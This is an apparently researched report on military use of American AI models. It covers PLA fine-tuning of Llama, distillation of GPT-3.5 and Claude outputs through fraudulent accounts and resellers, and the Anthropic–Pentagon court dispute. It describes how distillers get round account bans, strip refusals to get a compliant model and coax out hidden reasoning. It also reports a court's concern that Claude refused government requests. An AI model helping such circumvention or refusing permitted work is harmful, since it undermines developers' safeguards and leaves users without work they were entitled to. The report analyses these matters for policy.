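Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first generation, allowed only non-commercial research. ChatBIT might have met that condition, but the agreement also banned using the model, modified versions of it, or any data it produced for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". For Llama 2, Meta allowed most commercial use and moved the military ban to a separate document, the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among the forbidden uses.

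Neither document defines "military". That hardly matters here, since the authors had put the military purpose in their abstract.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta also told Mobile World Live that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

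The second point weakens the first, because if the PLA could have used a Chinese model instead, Meta's ban would have denied it little even if the researchers had obeyed. Meta had a commercial reason to argue this way, since some in Washington were asking whether companies should release model weights at all. That same month, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, exempting them from its ban on military use.

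### Why Meta had no practical remedy

Under the first licence, a user who broke the terms automatically lost permission to use the model. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let the company end the permission, after which the user had to delete the model. But Meta had no way to check whether the Academy of Military Science had deleted its copies.

Meta could have sued in California, where both licences sent disputes. The first licence granted its permissions under "Meta's copyright interests", so a claim would have depended on whether copyright covers model weights, which is uncertain. Henderson and Lemley describe a further difficulty, which is that American courts treat some licence terms as conditions, whose breach can infringe copyright, and others as promises, enforceable only as a contract. Under a 2010 ruling, a breach can count as infringement if the broken term is sufficiently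 connected to the rights that copyright protects. A ban on military use concerns the purpose of the work, while copyright mainly protects against copying, so Meta might have lost on this point too.

To win a contract claim, Meta would have needed to show that the researchers had agreed to the terms. The first licence treated using the model as acceptance. But unofficial copies of Llama were circulating in 2023, and a court might have wanted better evidence that someone who had downloaded one had agreed. Meta would also have struggled to prove a financial loss, since it charged nothing for the model. If it had won damages, it would have had to collect them in China from parts of the Chinese army.

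Meta couldn't realistically punish the breach by withholding later versions either, because it published its new models for anyone to download, including PLA researchers. A joint project that gave weights only to member governments could at least withhold its next model if it learned of a breach. Meta had given Llama 2 users an email address for reporting violations, but this violation became known because the ChatBIT team disclosed it.

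Other developers were not obviously better prepared. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in a 2023 review of ten leading developers, all ten published the uses they forbade, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Cheung calls Llama's military restrictions "paper tigers", which seems fair for a user beyond the reach of American courts, though an American defence contractor would have had more reason to take them seriously.

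### How little computing the fine-tuning needed

The researchers also depended very little on Meta for computing power. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how its weights should change. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on one trillion tokens and the same-sized version of Llama 2 on two trillion. Training the Llama 2 version therefore took about 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.56 × 10²³, operations.

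The fine-tuning estimate needs some assumptions, because only the number of dialogues, about 100,000, is known. If each dialogue has 500 tokens and the model goes through the whole set three times, it processes 150 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimate also assumes that the team used an Nvidia A100, a chip common at the time, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second.

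| | If the base was the first Llama | If the base was Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in Meta's original training | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations in the original training | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.56 × 10²³ |
| Operations in the fine-tuning (assumed data) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Original training ÷ fine-tuning | about 6,700 | about 13,000 |
| Original training on one A100 | about 20 years | about 40 years |
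| Fine-tuning on one A100 | about 26 hours | about 26 hours |

If the dialogues were ten times longer, the fine-tuning would take eleven days on one chip, which is still within reach of an ordinary university laboratory. But a single A100 does not have enough memory to adjust all 13 billion weights at once. The team could have split the work among several chips for a few hours, or used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. Cheung describes this method and cites the ChatBIT paper.

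Vicuna provides a rough check, since LMSYS made it by fine-tuning a Llama model of the same size on about 70,000 conversations for around $300. The estimate covers only one successful run. Collecting the dialogues, testing the results and paying the researchers probably cost far more than the computing.

Dividing the first figure by the second cancels out the model's size, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens. A larger shared model would take more compute to fine-tune, but it would also have taken more to train. The members of a joint project would share the large expense of training, and a defence ministry could pay for the military fine-tuning from its own budget without anyone noticing an unusual demand for chips.

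### Radar jamming and other military uses of foreign models

ChatBIT answers questions, but an October 2024 paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state company that builds China's military aircraft, described a use closer to combat. AVIC researchers used Llama 2 to help train a simulated aircraft to defend itself by jamming enemy radar. Cheung explains that Llama provided the general settings for the jamming, while a second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted to the enemy's manoeuvres from moment to moment.

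In one simulation the combined system's reward score rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. A simulation's designers define this score, so the increase does not mean that an aircraft would jam 25 per cent more radars. iHLS's *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power*, apparently about the same paper, attributes the work to the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and reports that the system made better decisions than experienced human specialists. That much larger claim would also need testing outside a simulation.

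Separately, researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker, explored using models such as Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

A wider survey came in June 2025 from Recorded Future. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, examined PLA newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, purchasing records and contractors' publicity for signs that the army was using language models in intelligence work. Several of the patent applications mentioned foreign models:

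- In June 2024 the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute proposed turning online reports of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis, and discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- In October 2024 the National University of Defense Technology proposed using language models to process satellite images, with repeated references to small versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama.
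- In December 2024 Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT authors, and colleagues proposed a system that would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They named Llama among the possible models, alongside several Chinese ones.

Geng's application came six weeks after Meta told Reuters that the PLA's use of its models was unauthorised. Applicants often list many models to broaden a patent, so the application does not prove that Geng's team used Llama again. It does suggest that the team was not embarrassed to name Llama after Meta's objection. OpenAI had more control over GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it hosted the model and could have closed the institute's account if it had recognised the user.

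The purchasing records are weaker evidence. Haver found only three likely cases of the military or arms industry buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence purposes, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. In one of the three, a state shipbuilding institute wanted software that worked with an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But many developers have copied that interface's format so that customers can switch models easily, and the institute may have had another company's model in mind.

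### Whether ChatBIT was more than a weak prototype

There is a good case for not taking ChatBIT very seriously. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called its 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and wondered what the researchers had really achieved. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens, and Vicuna was fine-tuned on fewer conversations than ChatBIT. Pineau's doubt about the result is more persuasive, because a small set of dialogues can teach a model military vocabulary and the expected style of answer but is unlikely to make a mediocre model much better at reasoning.

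The published test would not reveal the difference, because BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference, whether or not its facts are right. A model trained on Chinese military dialogues should score higher on Chinese military questions than a general chatbot. Even so, the gains were small, and Vicuna was already more than a year old when the paper appeared. Cheung reports that the researchers considered ChatBIT good enough to deploy for answering military questions and supporting operations, though they had an obvious interest in thinking so. There is no public evidence that any PLA unit adopted it.

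The sceptics can also point to Chinese developers' later choices, which suggest that Llama was useful for a time and then replaceable. DataExa, a company that sells intelligence software to the PLA, said in October 2023 that the platform behind its military model included Llama and two other model families. A video the next month showed its intelligence chatbot using ChatGLM, a Chinese model, and in September 2024 the company applied for a patent on a military model based on Alibaba's Qwen. By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence industry purchasing documents, though some documents contained more than one.

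This makes the breach less harmful than the first headlines suggested, but it doesn't make Meta's licence any more effective. The researchers had the weights, and they or their colleagues could have repeated the procedure with each better model that Meta released. If they lost interest in Llama, it was most likely because Chinese companies had begun to offer better models in Chinese.

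## Training Chinese defence models on the outputs of American ones

Meta lost control of Llama because it published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their leading models private and offer only hosted access. Chinese military researchers have still trained their own models on the outputs of these hosted models.

### How distillation works

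In distillation, a researcher sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The researcher then trains a second model, the student, on the questions and answers. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | question and answer so far)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher produced. The loss falls as the student's predictions move closer to the teacher's answers. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that another model wrote the examples.

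The student model learns from whatever the teacher's answers contain, including facts, style and any written-out reasoning steps. It never receives the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ greatly in size and design. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a teacher can also be used to clean another model's training data and grade its attempts at hard problems.

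Much of what a teacher model has learned does not pass to the student model. A student trained on descriptions of software will not learn to diagnose illness, and a small student may lack the capacity to match its teacher even on the chosen task. The student picks up the teacher's safety training only to the extent that the examples show it, so a researcher who wants a compliant student can leave out the refusals.

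The researcher has the student model's weights and can run them on an isolated network. If the teacher model's supplier closes the researcher's account, the researcher can't get new answers from the teacher but can still use the student.

### What the Reuters and Jamestown review found

The broadest evidence of military distillation is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, published in AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who also wrote about ChatBIT, had analysed over 60 of the papers and published a separate account a day before the Reuters story. Reuters checked this literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

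Some of the work included in the total of 80 seems to involve a more ordinary kind of distillation, in which engineers shrink a large model to fit a small device. The total is therefore not a count of times Chinese researchers copied American models. In a 2024 paper, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support targeting when communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These are the review's most combat-related examples, but the reporting does not show that either model was distilled from an American language model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that most of the policing and surveillance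 research appears to distil Chinese models.

The clearest military case of training on an American model's outputs comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which uses unit numbers beginning with 96. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu et al., 2025) presents a model that writes short descriptions of what pieces of software do. ChatGPT was good at this, but using it meant sending the code to an untrusted third party, so the researchers trained an open-source model with 350 million parameters on example outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reported that it was comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task. A model of that size takes up less than a gigabyte and can run on a laptop.

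Reuters reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. That would be odd, since the researchers wanted to avoid the risk of sending such code to OpenAI, and their abstract doesn't mention military code. More likely, GPT-3.5 summarised harmless code, and the unit planned to process sensitive code with the student model, which could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI's records would then have shown only a customer asking for descriptions of ordinary software, which is a routine request from programmers.

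The method was also public. Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, had already used GPT-3.5 to train a model of the same size at the University of Notre Dame, and the two papers have much the same abstract. The unit had repeated published American work, which makes its result less impressive but also shows how little skill it took.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier for social media monitoring and content moderation. A civilian-only limit would have allowed this because it is not a military use, though many people would object to the classifier being used this way in China. Unless the researchers had special permission, their use of Claude violated Anthropic's policy of not serving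 China.

Cheung adds a third case, in which researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They used OpenAI's InstructGPT to generate eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that this greatly improved their own model.

Some of Cheung's other examples need more caution. Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide where a distilled model came from, but its title describes a way of planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. Three of the article's endnotes also seem to have been swapped, so the reference for the Claude classifier leads to a paper about attacks on military command systems. The GPT-3.5 case is better supported because the unit's own abstract confirms it.

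All three American teacher models were old or small. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022 and GPT-3.5 later that year, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Cheung points out that Chinese military journals take one or two years to publish, so these papers describe experiments with the models of 2023 and 2024. The same laboratories might be doing more advanced work now, and they have good reason not to publish it.

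### The dispute over large-scale extraction

The American government and AI companies are more worried about commercial developers, who are accused of distilling on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which accompanies an October 2026 report, notes that these are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

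Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The companies allegedly got round this through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which would not look unusual for one busy programmer. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive questions, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

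The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April 2026. In a memo reported in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed entities "principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. Kratsios also conceded that the copied models do not have the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. On 22 April, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

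By November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee described the matter as settled. Their report states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. The committees drew partly on a joint September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the government's cybersecurity agency.

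Beijing rejects the accusations, calls American policy AI "hegemonism" and says American firms have done similar things. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation and attributed the model to its own innovations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memo as part of a new round of technology controls prompted by American unease about Chinese progress.

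Outsiders can't easily determine how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases from the many chatbot answers posted online. CNAS says a proper test would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It still considers the evidence strong enough to act on, partly because competitive companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't benefit them.

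The military connection in these accusations is indirect. A company trains its model partly on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, and the PLA then downloads them. The PLA itself is not accused of running the accounts. The four companies that Anthropic accused make the four models named in the PLA notice of May 2026. Nobody has shown how much those models learned from Claude. If they learned a lot, a PLA unit could benefit from an American hosted model without sending it a question.

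### What hosted access still achieves

Hosting its own models let Anthropic detect misuse much better than Meta could. Meta learned about ChatBIT after the researchers published a paper, while Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. A host can also ban accounts, demand proof of identity and hide the teacher model's reasoning steps, although CNAS reports that carefully written prompts can sometimes reveal them.

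These measures make access more expensive but don't prevent it. CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. According to CNAS, resellers can disguise who is asking and from where, but they cannot hide the question, because the model has to process it. However, Anthropic may never see the question if a customer uses Claude through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers.

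Small projects are the hardest to catch. A military laboratory that wanted 100,000 examples, the number of dialogues used to build ChatBIT, could collect them in six and a half weeks with 87 accounts working at the rate of the alleged Alibaba accounts. Anthropic says it found DeepSeek's alleged campaign, which was only 50% larger, so detection is possible. But DeepSeek was seeking general reasoning, which requires telltale prompts, whereas requests to summarise code look like normal work.

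The host's strongest remaining power is control over access to new versions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller that wants to keep up has to query each new version, which gives the host another chance to detect it. In *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, describes distillation as "transferring selected capabilities" to a cheaper local system, "not achieving independence from frontier AI".

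This dependence matters more for some uses than others. A planning system that needs the best available reasoning would fall behind without new outputs from American models, but a tool that summarises code can stay useful for years, and the unit that owns it may have no reason to collect more.

### When the user is a member state

Anthropic's first safeguard is to refuse Chinese customers. A joint project could not refuse a member state, which would have helped pay for the model and might have thousands of officials using it legitimately. A defence laboratory in that state would need no false accounts or resellers. It could ask a civilian ministry to query the model on its behalf, and the project's records would show an authorised user in a member state.

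The laboratory's requests would also be hard to detect by volume. If a member's hospitals, schools and ministries sent the model a million questions a day, the laboratory's 100,000 would equal a tenth of one day's traffic. The project could set a quota, but one large enough for a national health service would leave plenty of requests for the army to use.

The project might forbid distillation altogether as a condition of access, but civilian users could fairly object. A hospital that is not allowed to send patients' records abroad would want a small model on its own computers, for much the same reason that Unit 96941 wanted one. OpenAI offers business customers tools for making such models from its own models. If the project allowed distillation for approved civilian purposes, the member would hold the weights of each distilled model, and the project would have no more control over them than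 Meta had over Llama, although the full model would stay on the host's computers.

The host would have to read members' questions to tell approved distillation from unapproved distillation. Governments might not accept that, especially if the computers were in another member's territory, because the questions could reveal tax investigations or trade negotiations as well as military work. Vaynman and Volpe describe this trade-off between detection and secrecy. Members could ask for the kind of privacy that Amazon promises its customers, but then the host could no longer see the questions, which are the only sign of misuse that a reseller cannot disguise.

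States may also try to limit a supplier's right to cut them off. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves first, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. According to Cheung, the legal scholar Han Shuo of Xiangtan University has proposed a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee even if the owners objected. The proposal is not Chinese law. Han argues that copyright law already leaves suppliers' bans on distillation practically unenforceable.

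A joint project would give its members a right to the model's answers from the start in return for a contribution, an arrangement close to Han's licence. The members could still agree in advance that any of them caught distilling the model for its armed forces would lose access to the next version. That penalty would hurt a state that relied on the shared model for its hospitals and tax offices, but it would hurt the army much less if the distilled model already did what the army needed.

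## US developers' limits on military use and the Pentagon's response, 2024 to 2026

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) could ask American developers to change their rules, whereas Chinese military researchers had to get round them. OpenAI, Meta and Google all dropped or loosened their bans on military use in 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic made many exceptions for the Pentagon but insisted on two restrictions. The Pentagon then tried to exclude Anthropic from military work, and two American courts had to decide how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms.

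### How OpenAI, Meta and Google withdrew their bans

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses listed in its usage policies. Users still could not use its models to develop weapons or harm people, but an army could now use them to write reports or software. OpenAI said the old wording had made it unclear whether the policies allowed some projects the company approved of, such as work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on securing widely used software.

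OpenAI had replaced a ban on a kind of user with a ban on certain uses. The new rule was harder to enforce because OpenAI had to know not only that a customer was an army, but also what the army was doing with the model's answers.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta exempted US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban on military use of Llama. It later extended the exemption to several allied governments but kept the ban for most of the world.

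In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded that year with principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those exclusions on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

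No public evidence shows that the government forced any of these changes. The companies wanted military customers, and some of their leaders also thought that helping the armed forces was right. Each company had written its own rule, so it could withdraw the rule without anyone else's consent. A joint project could protect its limit better by putting it in a treaty that all members would have to agree to amend. A limit that appeared only in an acceptable use policy written by the project's managers would be about as easy to withdraw as Google's principles were.

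### Defense Llama and GenAI.mil

On the day Meta opened Llama to the American military, the data company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale offered the model only inside controlled government computer systems and suggested using it to plan operations and study an adversary's weaknesses.

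The ChatBIT team had used much the same method on an older Llama, but Scale had permission and probably far better data. Defense Llama may not have been very good. Scale's advertising showed it recommending guided bombs for an attack on a building, and weapons experts told the news site The Intercept that the answer was worthless.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff across the department access to commercial models. The first was Google's Gemini, added ten months after Google withdrew its pledge on weapons.

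### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would select and attack people without a human decision.

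Anthropic was therefore defending a much narrower limit than a civilian-only one, since the military could use Claude to plan an attack as long as a person decided whom to kill.

Anthropic had very little power to enforce even these two restrictions. Lin's order describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the questions that military users asked, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The company had less information about its military customer than about the resellers allegedly distilling Claude for Chinese firms.

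Nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke either restriction. It worked under them for about two years without recorded complaint, and in that time gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This is some evidence that a contract can restrain a military that takes legal advice, even when the supplier cannot monitor it. But the evidence is weak, because the Pentagon may never have wanted to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon has said that it did not intend to, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

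### The demand for all lawful uses

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging drafts by email.

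Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account Lin treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. Anthropic had until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

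These two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act is for products that the country needs, while the supply chain laws are for products that may be dangerous to use. They make more sense together as pressure on a supplier that the Pentagon wanted to keep, but on different terms.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

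### The case for the supplier and the case for the government

Anthropic had two reasons for its restrictions. On weapons, it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and it had tested the model more than any customer had. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows uses that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but combining such records for millions of people used to require a large staff. If AI can do this with few people, a promise to stay within the law gives the public less protection than it used to.

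Anthropic also claimed the freedom any seller ordinarily has to decide what to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it would not accept Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon objected that voters elect a president to command the armed forces but do not elect a software company's managers. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, an officer might have to follow different rules for each program, and a company could change its rules during a war. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have had good reason to object.

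Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive's conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, in which the executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's performance. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Even so, the incident gave the Pentagon reason to expect disputes about its contract at bad moments.

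By then a Pentagon official could reasonably have found Anthropic hard to trust. That would have been a good reason to buy from another company, as Anthropic had invited the Pentagon to do. It was a much weaker reason to tell a contractor that it could not use Claude in its own accounts department. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to give that order.

### Two laws and two courts

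Hegseth used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress passed one in 2010 to protect national security computer systems from sabotage, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. Anthropic challenged everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

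| Measure | What it did | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Cited no statute | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2010 law, March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin struck it down |
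| Designation under the 2018 law, March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

The "supply-chain risk" label was unusual for an American company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never before publicly designated a company under the 2010 law. Such labels usually go to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

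### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as a rule against hidden attacks and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract.

The Pentagon had also narrowed its technical case. In early March Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, which the government did not dispute. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and many other software suppliers could attempt the same kind of sabotage.

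Lin concluded that the government had acted mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the measures. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model, which would be strange if it feared sabotage.

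Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required, including a reasoned look at milder measures. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. Lin did not decide whether the two restrictions were wise. Lin wrote in an earlier ruling that questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes that ruling with approval and wants Congress to answer those questions.

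### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

The majority paid more attention to the model's behaviour than to what Anthropic could do remotely. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of such models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s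 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

This is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not switch Claude off. A model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company knowing. It is less clear how often this would happen in military use. One refusal in Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

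The courts disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also thought that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It left weighing the risks to the president and the defence secretary.

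Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Critics of the ruling worry about its reach. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and increases uncertainty for contractors.

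### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit's decision left Lin's ruling in place. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's challenge to an earlier order of Lin's had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided. Together, the two rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may buy it for unrelated business.

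On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

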